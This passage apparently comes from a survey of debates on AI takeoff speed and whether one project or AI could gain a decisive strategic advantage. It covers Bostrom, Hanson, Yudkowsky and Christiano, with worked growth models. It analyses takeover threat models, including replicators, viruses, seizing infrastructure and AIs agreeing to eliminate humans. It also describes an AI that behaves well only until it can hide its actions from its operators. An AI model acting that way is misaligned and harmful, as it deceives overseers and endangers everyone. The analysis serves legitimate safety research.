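Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) examined recalcitrance, the denominator of the formula. If effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out, and intelligence increases by the same amount every month, without an explosion. Recalcitrance could rise this way because the AI makes the easy improvements first. Benthall wrote that Bostrom had not mentioned rising recalcitrance. That is unfair as a general statement,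 since Bostrom expected it for diet, drugs and eventually emulated brains, but he gave it little weight for AI between the crossover and superintelligence.

Benthall then tried to show that recalcitrance would be high. He argued that intelligence depends on prediction, and that an agent can improve its predictions in four ways: calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with better assumptions, or getting better data. Hardware limits how fast the agent can calculate, and its accuracy can't improve once the calculation is perfect. It can't sensibly choose its starting assumptions, because they are whatever it believes before seeing any evidence. That leaves data and hardware, which it has to get from the outside world.

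All of these limits exist, but the argument doesn't establish how far away they are. Exact calculation is impractical for most interesting problems, so a program could become enormously better at approximation before it could improve no further. An AI with money and an internet connection could also buy hardware and collect data. Benthall accepted that his case was not decisive and that much depends on the AI's surroundings. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, similarly suspected that exponentially growing complexity might put up a wall, which might also explain why whales and elephants, with their bigger brains, are not superintelligent. He called this a hypothesis and said nobody knew enough to do more than guess.

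Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, accused Bostrom of circular reasoning. Fodor argued that each of Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance makes a fast takeoff plausible only to somebody who already assumes that an important step is fast. An AI may jump ahead when a lagging component catches up, but it does so within days only if the component improves within days. The distance from a dull person to Einstein may be short on the scale of possible minds, but this doesn't determine how long AI researchers need to cover it. A finished AI might read a library in an afternoon, but the pace of progress depends on how long it takes to build the next, better AI. Fodor also doubted that researchers with a promising system would leave affordable hardware unused for years. Somebody in Grace's group had already made the same complaint about reading, saying that an AI that could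 read very fast would presumably have read most of the internet on its way to human level.

Calling Bostrom's argument circular seems too strong. He described several ways a jump could happen, and the argument doesn't become circular because nobody knows how likely they are. But Fodor was right that Bostrom gave little evidence about the likelihood. One person who replied to him made the smaller, reasonable point that a shorter distance in intelligence should at least tend to take less time to cross.

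Fodor's other objections were physical. A superintelligence would need new technology to take over the world, and new technology needs experiments, prototypes, factories, raw materials and legal permits. Faster thinking doesn't speed up chemical reactions or building contractors. A commenter replied that the AI could start with a tiny self-replicating machine that doubled every hundred seconds, and could have a million nuclear missiles within hours by extracting uranium from the sea. Another answered that seawater contains so little uranium that the machines would have to process a volume of water on the scale of the Mediterranean. The first commenter then suggested lethal viruses instead. Their disagreement depends on whether an AI could design working replicators without a long period of trial and error. An AI that could do this wouldn't need most of Fodor's factories and permits, but otherwise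 a takeover within days looks very hard.

Most of this counts against a takeoff of hours or days, which is how Fodor understood Bostrom's claim. Bostrom's moderate takeoff allows time for many experiments. It also lasts long enough for rival projects' takeoffs to overlap, so a fast start no longer determines which project wins.

### What a six-month lead is worth

In chapter 5, Bostrom linked the number of winners to the speed of the takeoff. Like the Singularity Institute, he expected a fast takeoff to have a single winner. He thought a slow one could well have several, because perhaps no project would get far enough ahead to dominate, and that a moderate one could have either outcome.

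He compared these speeds with the gaps between rivals in past technology races, mostly for bombs and space projects. According to Grace's summary, the leader was usually ahead by a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the United States. The first American satellite reached orbit less than four months after Sputnik in 1957. With gaps like these, a takeoff that lasts a week produces one winner, while one that lasts thirty years probably doesn't. The history is less useful for predicting the outcome of a two-year takeoff. These races were also between large states seeking prestige and military power, and AI companies may copy each other faster or more slowly than those states did.

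Bostrom thought that one project might win even if several projects' takeoffs overlapped. If feedback accelerates growth, a project that starts just behind the leader may be far less capable when the leader becomes superintelligent. A reader's 2020 summary of *Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that such feedback makes the leader more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast".

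A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the point. Suppose two projects follow the same law of growth, and each begins its takeoff with an intelligence *I* of 1, in arbitrary units. The follower begins six months after the leader, and neither learns anything from the other. Let the constant *k* be 18 months.

If effort equals *I* and recalcitrance stays at *k*, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*. Intelligence grows exponentially, and the leader is always e^(6/18), or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the follower. The leader reaches an intelligence of 10 after 41 months, when the follower is at 7.2.

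If the system gets easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent, so that recalcitrance is *k*/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*²/*k*, and the leader's intelligence after *t* months is 18/(18 − *t*). At first this looks much like the exponential case. After 12 months the leader is at 3 and the follower at 1.5. The leader reaches 10 at 16.2 months, when the follower is at about 2.3. Seven weeks later the leader reaches 100 and the follower is at 2.9. After five more days the leader is at 1,000 and the follower is still just under 3.

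In Benthall's case, which fits the same framework, recalcitrance is *k* times *I*, so d*I*/d*t* = 1/*k* and both projects gain one unit every 18 months.

| Recalcitrance as *I* rises | Growth law | Leader reaches 10 after | Follower at that time | Ratio between them afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | d*I*/d*t* = 1/*k* | 162 months | 9.7 | Shrinks towards 1 |
| Stays constant | d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k* | 41 months | 7.2 | Stays at 1.4 |
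| Falls | d*I*/d*t* = *I*²/*k* | 16.2 months | 2.3 | Grows without limit |

The lead is six months in every row, so the differences between rows come from the shape of the curve, which matters far more than the length of the lead. Doubling the lead to a year would raise the exponential ratio only from 1.4 to 1.9. Exponential growth is the borderline case, in which the ratio between leader and follower stays constant. Someone who thinks one project will win a moderate takeoff therefore needs a reason to believe that improvement gets easier as the AI gets smarter, or that the leader can turn a modest ratio into control.

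In the last row, the formula gives infinite intelligence at 18 months, which can't happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that the formula leaves out the time each round of improvement takes, in which a new version of the AI is designed, trained and tested. Intelligence can reach infinity at a finite date only if the length of these rounds falls towards zero quickly enough. If rounds have a minimum length, intelligence may grow faster than exponentially, but it never becomes infinite.

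This correction hardly helps the follower. If the projects can improve only once a month, gaining *I*²/18 each time, the leader is at about 9 after 18 months and the follower at 2.6, so the explosion comes later than before. After 22 months the leader is at about 209 and the follower at 5. The paper lists the leader's widening gap over a rival a few months behind as one of the dangers of recursive self-improvement, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

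### If the follower can copy

The calculation assumed that the follower learns nothing from the leader, which is unrealistic. If spies, published papers and departing employees instead let the follower match whatever the leader had two months earlier, the leader is only 12 percent ahead under exponential growth. Under the accelerating law, with the same two-month lag, the follower is at 4.7 when the leader reaches 10, about twice what it would have reached alone, but only at 8.3 when the leader reaches 100. Even if copying took a week, the follower would be at about 73 when the leader reached 1,000. To stay close, it would have to copy faster and faster as the leader accelerated.

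Participants in Grace's group disagreed about how long copying would take. One of them, writing as Larks, understood Bostrom to claim that a project would need months to change its approach even if it could see a rival's code, and asked why it couldn't just run the code. DanielFilan answered years later that the project might take a while to accept that its own technology was going to lose, and that the code might be written for different computers. These are reasons to expect some delay, but neither is a strong reason to expect months of it, especially if the follower is a government that has watched closely and prepared for this.

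In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that secrecy might be enough for one project to win a gradual takeoff. During the industrial era, a power with a thirty-year lead could have conquered everyone else. Ironclad steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. If AI makes history run 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months should give the same advantage. He didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up by the same factor, because humans would still hold the secrets. The leading project could use everyone's published discoveries and keep its own secret, so it could pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. He thought there was a more than 30 percent chance that a single project would be able to take over, even in a gradual takeoff.

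Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, withdrew his earlier argument, explaining that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90 percent of the leading car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Public discoveries, like the wind, help the leader and its rivals equally. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a stock of secrets that used to give a three-year lead gives less than four months, and the leader has to find ten times as many secrets to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo still thought that one corporation could probably gain a decisive advantage if it was doing about 30 percent of the important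 research when a takeoff of several years began.

The correction supports Grace's observation about the crossover. A project that gets most of its progress from the outside world shares that progress with its rivals, so secrecy protects only the part it produces itself. After the crossover, the project produces most of its progress itself, so secrecy protects most of that progress and it shares little with its rivals.

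The same problem arises for countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses the distinction between exponential and faster growth to conclude, tentatively, that the country with the best AI could outgrow all others, but only with a large and coordinated effort to stop them from copying its technology. That effort would go against the interests of the country's own companies, which would want to sell their AI abroad. For example, American AI might tell German workers how to build better robots in existing German factories, and Germany would then have the robots. A commenter replied that leaks would become rare once AI systems had replaced everybody who knew the secrets, since spies would have no employees to recruit. This seems right about human spies, but customers could still copy a robot by taking it apart.

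### How much better would one project have to be?

In a guest contribution to Grace's post, Christiano assessed chapter 5 by comparing a single project with the world economy. He wrote that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the method is enormously better. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to compete with the rest of the world. That would be equivalent to a budget of 10 trillion dollars, about an eighth of what the world produced in 2014. With a 1,000-fold increase, the team would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. Christiano considered a big enough jump conceivable but unlikely.

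The participant diegocaleiro thought Bostrom was asking too much by requiring a dominant project to control half the world economy. On this view, a project could dominate by controlling something smaller that matters more, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. It could also steal instead of producing, and if it stole faster than the economy grew, it would eventually own most of what other people made.

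Christiano answered that the theft would work only if the AI was better at stealing than the rest of the world was at preventing it. He thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to lose their own to it. He took more seriously the possibility that some resource, perhaps the ability to do AI research, would suddenly become far more important. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might then have 90 percent of what mattered. But this too would have to happen quickly and unexpectedly, or everybody else would invest in the resource beforehand.

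Christiano's figure of 10,000 is a good answer to the claim that a clever small team could take over through ordinary business success. It is less relevant to a project that already has a large share of the world's computers, because a budget of a hundred billion dollars reduces the required factor to 100. It also measures power roughly as income, but a group that could disable other countries' weapons might not need much income.

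Grace added that an AI can be immensely powerful without giving anyone a decisive advantage. All the copies of a program together might be more capable than humanity, but they don't act as one if its maker has sold them to thousands of organisations with different aims. She thought new technologies usually turned out this way. For example, she said the lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret in the hope of taking over the world, even though writing must have looked like a good way to speed up progress.

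### Using the advantage

Bostrom thought the winning project could be large or small. Most routes to superintelligence other than AI would, in his view, need a large organisation, but a small team might build a superintelligent AI if other people had already published most of the necessary ideas. He also distinguished the people who work on a project from those who control it, since thousands of engineers might build an AI that takes orders from a handful of officials. A government that saw an intelligence explosion coming would probably want to monitor the leading projects or take them over, and it is easier to nationalise the few most successful projects than to ban all projects. But a small project that had been secret from the beginning might escape notice, or officials might fail to see what was happening.

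A project with a decisive advantage would still have to decide whether to form a singleton. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and didn't try to conquer the world with them. In 1946 it proposed, in the Baruch Plan, to put nuclear technology under an international body, and the Soviet Union refused. Bostrom gave several reasons why a human organisation might hold back. People get less and less out of additional wealth and territory, so they rarely stake everything on a chance of getting much more. Many follow moral rules even when breaking the rules would benefit them. They may not be sure how strong they are. A takeover is also costly, and its leaders need the cooperation of many others, who may refuse, leak the plan or overthrow them.

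Bostrom thought these reasons would restrain a superintelligent AI much less. An AI that wants to produce as much of something as possible values the second galaxy as highly as the first. In the reading group, Larks suggested that the United States would probably have declined an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, while an AI with no aversion to risk and no moral rules might take the gamble. The AI would also be better at judging its own strength, and its copies could all share the same goal, so it would not have to overcome internal opposition, as a government might with its generals.

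The argument about risk depends on the AI's goals. An AI whose only goal was a limited task, or that had learned to respect certain rules absolutely, might decline the gamble as a government would. The other reasons depend on ability and organisation, where Bostrom's contrast between humans and AI is weaker than it looks because people can use AI too. He listed AI solutions to the loyalty problem among the things that could help a leading project stay ahead, and a president whose army consisted of loyal AI systems would have no reluctant generals either.

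## The case for gradual and widely shared progress

Hanson thought that no single project was likely to gain a decisive advantage, and he had given a reason in 1999, before the Singularity Institute existed. In "Dreams of Autarky", an essay that he and Yudkowsky excerpt in their debate, he complained that futurists expect technology to become far more self-sufficient than anything in a modern economy. They imagine space colonies that make all they need and factories without suppliers. Hanson suspected that people picture the future this way because their ancestors lived in small, self-sufficient tribes.

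He thought the idea of one small group taking over the world had the same fault. For a takeover to work, progress in the group's field would have to depend only on advances in that field, and the group would have to be able to keep making those advances alone. Ordinary technology depends on advances from all over the world. A small isolated team becomes more capable over time, but a small team that trades with everyone else also improves and stays far ahead.

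### Engelbart's team

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to build tools that help it build better tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson then described a real team that had come close to trying this. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to get better at improving computers. His group developed the mouse, hypertext and networked computers, and in 1968 demonstrated its work to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. If a head start in self-improving tools could let a team outpace the rest of the world, this one should have had a good chance. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.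 Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community that builds and uses the tools.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his loop was too weak. If a team expects better software to make its researchers 20 percent more productive, but overestimates tenfold how much of their effort goes into dealing with the typewriter, the real gain is 2 percent, because most of the hard work happens in the researchers' heads. A small team also gets most of its progress from outside, so improving its own work hardly speeds up its overall progress, as in Grace's later calculation about Google.

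So both men could explain why Engelbart didn't race ahead, but they disagreed about whether an AI would be in his position. Yudkowsky expected the AI to do the mental work itself, so that each improvement would speed up nearly everything that goes into the next one.

### Fast growth with no front-runner

Hanson expected fast progress. He guessed, from the history of economic growth that Bostrom later cited, that the next big change would make the world economy double every week to every month. He expected brain emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains, to bring this about sooner than hand-written AI would. He also put the chance that the historical pattern would break at between a quarter and a half.

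He doubted that one project would leave the rest behind. He thought there was less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he believed Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 percent.

Hanson cared about past transitions partly because of how unequal they were. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals. Farming and industry produced much less unequal results, he thought mainly because information leaked more easily. He also argued that the best competitor tends to pull further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. The lead tends to be smaller when rivals can copy each other, or when firms buy from each other, because then the winner's suppliers gain too. Yudkowsky agreed with these conditions but added one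 he thought decisive for AI, which was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement.

Hanson roughly estimated that an AI able to take over the world must be about ten billion times as capable as one person, since the world contains about ten billion people. That is 33 doublings. Even if the rest of the world did not improve, an AI that started at the level of one person would have to double its capability about every fifteen hours to reach that level in three weeks. Yudkowsky expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point. He expected it to then improve by a factor of between a hundred and a million before it had nanotechnology, which would provide the remaining gain.

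Yudkowsky also argued more generally that an AI that improves itself will either run out of improvements or improve explosively, because only exactly the right rate of diminishing returns would produce a gradual takeoff at a pace people could follow. Hanson compared this to a start-up that studies many possible models of demand for its product. Sales stagnate in half of them and soar in the other half, so the founders conclude that the company is a great investment. Investors are right to be suspicious of such reasoning, since very few million-dollar investments return billions. In real economies, dozens of things speed each other up while diminishing returns hold them back, and the total usually grows exponentially.

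The comparison is a good reason not to treat all possible curves as equally likely. But human researchers produced the whole record behind the comparison, and Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens when the researchers themselves improve.

### Content and architecture

Towards the end of the debate, Hanson traced the disagreement to two ways of improving an AI. One is to improve its architecture, by which he meant its most important and least modular features. The other is to improve its content, by which he meant its many small, modular features. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, developers with common standards can use each other's work. The whole industry may then grow very quickly, but it's hard to see how one project would get far ahead. A brilliant team has a better chance of doing so if architecture matters most. Hanson imagined twenty deep insights that each doubled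 a system's effectiveness. Together they would improve it about a millionfold, and he thought even this was nowhere near enough.

Hanson's example of the importance of content was Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team typed common-sense knowledge into a computer. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, and Hanson thought the program's admirers should take this conclusion seriously.

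Yudkowsky thought Cyc knew almost nothing. He argued that if someone replaced every English word in it with a random string, hardly anything in it would still refer to the world, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well after the same change. He also said that a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc, even though nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. Hanson answered that computers already did many things chimpanzees couldn't, and that nobody knew which weak ability would lead to stronger ones.

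In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. The land in and around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, yet nobody understands in depth why the city works so well. People don't worry that someone will discover a theory of cities, build one far better than any other and conquer the world with the profits. Cities work well because people have got many details right, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds.

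These views led to different predictions. Hanson said that AI would have to inherit big chunks of what people already know, and called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical architecture would be enough for human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to manage with a few programmers as teachers and, later, a large supply of electronic data.

The distinction between content and architecture doesn't determine how many winners there will be, though, because a company can keep a huge store of content to itself and a rival can copy a brilliant architecture from a published paper in a week.

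### Why Yudkowsky expected one project to pull away

Yudkowsky accepted that computers had not made anyone ruler of the world. A company with better software still has to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power station, and can't improve either. But he thought races become less stable as projects take over more of their own supply chains.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a world that has nanotechnology and emulated researchers who think 10,000 times as fast as people. A fifty-minute lead would give them about a year of extra work. In 2008, a laboratory that demonstrated a 50 percent improvement in a technology got a news article, and somebody then had to build a factory. If everybody could rebuild their weapons immediately, the same demonstration might cause a military crisis. Yudkowsky didn't expect this particular future, and he thought nanotechnology might well arrive gradually,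 because designing and debugging things would stay difficult even after making them became easy.

Carl Shulman, a guest in the debate, made a similar case about brain emulations. He argued that the first project able to run an emulated engineer for less than a human salary could put millions of copies to work on better emulations. Hanson called this a confusion about costs. A project that uses its own emulations gives up the money it could earn by hiring them out, so it has no special advantage over anyone else who can pay for research. Shulman replied that only this project would know how to make cheap emulations, and would therefore get far more research for each dollar. James Miller, another guest, pointed out that a promising rival could borrow all the money it needed. But the money wouldn't reveal how to make cheap emulations, so Shulman's argument depends on how long the method stays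 secret.

Yudkowsky thought AI projects would hardly need to guard their secrets, because an AI's improvements would mostly stay with the AI that made them. Two AIs with different designs that both see an apple would store what they learn in what amounts to two different languages. Programmers in 2008 almost never bought ready-made knowledge for a new AI, because it was easier to let the program learn again from data. Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in a variety of styles, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then converge on a standard. He argued that commercial developers try much harder than visionaries to make their systems compatible, and that loners who start from scratch seldom beat them.

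Yudkowsky also had a reply that grants Hanson most of this. Even if the AIs trade improvements and none of them gets far ahead of the others, people still can't install the improvements in their brains. Humans would be like a country that can't adopt any new technology, and the AIs might agree to get rid of them. Hanson thought the AIs would hold back because they need property rights and other institutions to keep peace with each other, and killing the humans would put these institutions at risk. This is a real deterrent if humans are one group among many that the rules protect, but it is weaker if the AIs can easily tell themselves apart from humans, since many societies have protected property among citizens while taking it from outsiders.

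Yudkowsky said that his core argument did not depend on a one-week takeoff and would work just as well with a two-year one. Hanson pointed out that if people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but has been done before. The dispute had then moved from computer speed to security, which matters in much the same way for a human conspiracy.

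### Brains and evolution

The human brain was Yudkowsky's main evidence that a modest change could have enormous effects. It is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same structure, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human scientist. He concluded that improving a mind is very different from adding more minds of the same kind. He also thought minds could become much more capable than ours, because neurons are less than a millionth as fast as transistors and people make many obvious mistakes in reasoning.

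Hanson accepted that evolution had probably missed some large improvements, but this doesn't show that they are easy to find. Someone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory of history, in which everything speeds up when an innovation changes the process of innovation itself, as sex did for evolution and science did for people. By this theory, the arrival of human culture should have increased growth much more than farming or industry did, but Hanson said the three increases were similar in size. He also doubted that writing had caused farming, since few early farmers could write. Yudkowsky replied that he had been thinking about how fast designs improve, which population and output measure badly, and that he hadn't considered farming. Hanson wondered how anyone could be confident in a theory with so little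 connection to the historical record.

That complaint was fair, but Yudkowsky also objected that Hanson's models treated AIs as cheap, humanlike workers, "little black boxes", and left out what would happen if somebody opened a box and redesigned the brain inside. Hanson protested that he had written about communities of faster emulations. But faster emulations are still human minds, and his economic models did not allow for smarter ones.

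### Planning for a war

Hanson also worried about the effects of believing in a single winner. Anyone can describe a new technology as a total war, in which the other side wants complete victory and their own side must share nothing and allow no dissent. The belief can be self-fulfilling, because a total war exists once a substantial group thinks it does. But most conflicts in modern societies take place within systems of peace and property, where winners rarely use their gains to hurt the losers. Hanson wanted companies with new technologies to seek profits and let themselves become dependent on each other.

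Yudkowsky said he had never used such an inflammatory phrase. He replied with three possible landscapes:

- On smooth ground, nobody can dominate, even if everyone keeps secrets.
- On steep ground, one participant can dominate if people keep secrets, but not if they share.
- Where there are cliffs, sharing doesn't help. However much everyone has shared, somebody makes one more discovery and is then able to take over.

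Fear of a war can create one only if the advantage from a technological lead grows steeply. Yudkowsky thought this was probably true of nanotechnology, but that with AI the advantage would come in sudden jumps. He also denied that he wanted to impose his own values, since his plan was for the AI to work out what humanity as a whole would want. Hanson was not persuaded. He thought that announcing you are building an AI that will take over the world sounded like "a declaration of total war", however kind the AI might be. He added that if Yudkowsky's assumptions were true, he might well join his coalition.

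Yudkowsky was right that changing the vocabulary can't remove a cliff, but governments will act on their guesses about whether there is one. Miller imagined the American and Chinese militaries racing to build emulations. Both would prefer to go slowly, but each gains by taking risks. They would behave this way if they believed in the cliff, whether or not it existed.

### Soft takeoffs and services

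Hanson's view gained supporters outside economics. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Brian Tomasik wrote that he had long leaned towards Yudkowsky's picture. He changed his mind early in 2014, after a friend argued that human-level minds need so much computing power that progress would be slow and would spread. Tomasik noted that even human evolution was gradual in one sense, because no child was vastly more intelligent than its parents. He also thought data often matters more than clever algorithms. Google, for example, can answer obscure and misspelled searches partly because it has so many users that somebody has usually typed them before.

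Tomasik was also fairly convinced by the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall's argument that an AI trying to become a world power by improving itself would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people. Hall argued that it would do better to specialise, sell its services and buy what it needs, as most ambitious people do. Tomasik thought this could end badly too, because an AI that became a popular product and was installed everywhere might then seize control of the world's infrastructure with no more than human intelligence.

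He also thought a singleton was plausible in the long run, even after a soft takeoff, so gradual progress may only delay one. A king's servants can rebel, but a computer ruler can reprogram its servants to want to obey, so it would lose power only to an outside attacker.

K. Eric Drexler developed the distributed picture in much more detail in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which FHI published in 2019. He was a surprising person to do so, because Yudkowsky's scenarios relied on Drexler's ideas about molecular nanotechnology, and Hanson's 1999 essay had used Drexler's self-contained factories as an example of unrealistic self-sufficiency.

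Drexler began with the observation that engineers build AI systems for particular jobs. He described these systems as providing services, each of which performs a limited task with limited resources and delivers a result. To design a bridge, for example, one system might propose plans, a second might calculate the loads and a third might estimate the cost, and none of them would need a lasting goal of building bridges. AI research also consists of such tasks, and AI can take them over one at a time. AI then improves AI at an increasing pace, but the improvement happens across a whole industry and no program has to rewrite itself. If services cover every task, including creating new services, they are superintelligent as a whole without any of them being a superintelligent agent.

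Drexler accepted that people could still build such an agent. But it would appear in a world that already had very powerful services, which people could use to study it and defend themselves.

Yudkowsky had objected to this kind of model in the debate with Hanson. He compared a human ability to the final product of an economy. A country that can make toasters can make other things, and a system that can do a biologist's research can probably learn many other jobs. On this view, narrow services are inadequate for harder work such as research, and somebody builds a general mind because it does that work better. Drexler's model also leaves open who owns the services. If one company owned all of them, its directors could have a decisive advantage even if no AI were pursuing one.

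### A test for slow takeoff

Words like "soft" and "gradual" are hard to check against events, so Christiano proposed a measurement in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent annual growth, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. He claimed that the world will see very powerful AI, and its effects on the economy, before it sees incredibly powerful AI.

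A takeoff can pass this test and still be alarmingly fast. Suppose that world output follows a smooth curve on which each doubling takes half as long as the last:

| World output | Time for this doubling | Growth at a yearly rate | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 8 years | 9% | 8 |
| 2 to 4 | 4 years | 19% | 12 |
| 4 to 8 | 2 years | 41% | 14 |
| 8 to 16 | 1 year | 100% | 15 |
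| 16 to 32 | 6 months | 300% | 15.5 |

This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because the four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins. The curve has no discontinuities. But someone who waits for output to double in four years before taking AI seriously has only three and a half years before it grows another eightfold.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an online essay, distinguishes fast progress from discontinuous progress and applies the distinction to recursive self-improvement, which people had often treated as a reason to expect a jump. If a human-level AI can improve itself very quickly, progress must be very fast by then, but it may have sped up steadily along the way, as weak AI helped researchers a little and better AI helped them more. For a problem of the same difficulty, this smooth path even reaches superintelligence sooner than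 a jump would, because the acceleration starts earlier.

A commenter objected that continuity depends on the timescale, since the whole passage from pointed sticks to superintelligence would be a sudden jump on the timescale of evolution. The essay's author replied that the useful question is whether events continue an existing trend, which helps more in making predictions than in describing the past. The answer still depends on which trend is chosen. The curve in the table continues a pattern of accelerating growth, but it is a break for an economist who expects growth of 3 percent a year forever.

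### What Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted

In September 2021, Yudkowsky commented on Christiano's essay passage by passage. They disagreed more about the years before superintelligence than about what it could do (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano expected AI to transform the economy first, with growth reaching perhaps 50 percent a year at some point and 100 percent some years later. He described the opposing view as one in which growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30 percent.

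Yudkowsky said this was not his view. He expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until everybody suddenly died, so there would never be a year of 3,000 percent growth.

Yudkowsky's main reason was that better technology often has little effect on the economy. He argued that companies could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly help. An AI might also learn to drive perfectly and still not get permission to put cars on the road. Yudkowsky also doubted Christiano's expectation that people would be panicking about AI by then, since governments had let regulators keep working slowly during the COVID-19 pandemic.

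The test is therefore better at refuting Yudkowsky's prediction than at confirming it. If output doubles in four years and humanity survives, his prediction is wrong. If growth stays ordinary, both predictions survive, because Christiano can say that the acceleration hasn't started. Yudkowsky's forecast would come true only in an event that nobody would survive to record. Ordinary growth could also just mean that AI isn't very useful yet, which involves no danger.

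### Do worse versions come first?

Christiano's argument depends on the observation that if people can do something well after a year of work on a technology, they can usually do it a little less well after eleven months. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares three cases. Guns were at first worse than crossbows and improved over centuries through many separate inventions. Aircraft arrived much more suddenly, partly because so few people were working on them that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly because a bomb that lacks one essential part doesn't explode at all. AI is too valuable for people to neglect as they neglected flight, so anyone who expects sudden progress has to show that AI resembles nuclear weapons in this way.

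Yudkowsky agreed that there would be earlier and worse versions, but denied that a system with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the effect. The Chicago pile was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but it didn't provide slightly weaker nuclear power during that hour. In AI, AlphaGo added only a few new ideas to earlier programs, but it broke the trend in how well computers played Go. He also asked which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

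The Amazon example is weaker than the others. In some markets the best firm takes nearly everything even when a rival is almost as good, so a jump in rewards doesn't show a jump in ability.

Yudkowsky's example about deception is harder to answer. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing has good reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it if it didn't. Once it can hide everything, it may stop behaving well. Its behaviour can therefore change completely even if its ability to hide improves smoothly from week to week. Similarly, a general planning a coup waits until enough regiments are loyal to him.

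### Is there a threshold?

A gradual series of weaker AI systems would not help much if intelligence has a threshold beyond which a small improvement brings many new abilities. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is used to support this objection. Christiano replied in his essay that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technological ability, so small changes could produce large gains in it. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, he argued, so they should find such gains earlier and in smaller steps.

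Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He said Christiano had shown that evolution's circumstances were different, and had then gone back to assuming smooth progress. Yudkowsky argued that evolution, whatever it was selecting for, had changed a fairly small number of genes and produced an animal that could build nuclear reactors, so there must be some design that covers many fields at once. He accepted that systems like the language model GPT-3 offered another route, with shallower ability spread over many tasks, but he doubted that this route would double the economy before somebody found the deeper design.

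Evolution shows that a short path from chimpanzee to human exists, but not whether engineers will take it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* considers the threshold more directly. The AI researcher Stuart Russell listed four abilities that AI still needed: understanding language, accumulating knowledge, discovering new kinds of action and managing its own thinking. If a system were good at the first three but poor at the last, Christiano would expect it to be nearly as useful as one good at all four, while MIRI's researchers would expect it to be far less capable. People can look for evidence of who is right in real systems as each ability improves.

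### How quickly do ideas leak?

Even if we knew everything about thresholds, we would not know how many projects would win. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* treats a big enough jump as almost guaranteeing a singleton, but this assumes that nobody else makes the same jump soon afterwards. If the jump depends on an idea short enough to fit in an email, an employee can send it to ten competitors the same evening. Continuous progress can also lead to a single winner if a leading project stops publishing and keeps its lead.

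Hanson expected leaks, shared standards and trade to keep competitors close together, and the history of farming and industry supports him. But his mechanism works best when companies sell what they make. A commenter on the essay suggested that a team with a much better AI might first use it for its own research, because the team already understands that work and can avoid the trouble of designing and marketing a product. Customers would then have nothing to copy, so any leak would have to come from a spy, a thief or an employee who talks. A government that wanted to keep the lead for itself could do a lot to stop all three.

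## What the founding authors wrote about misuse and tyranny

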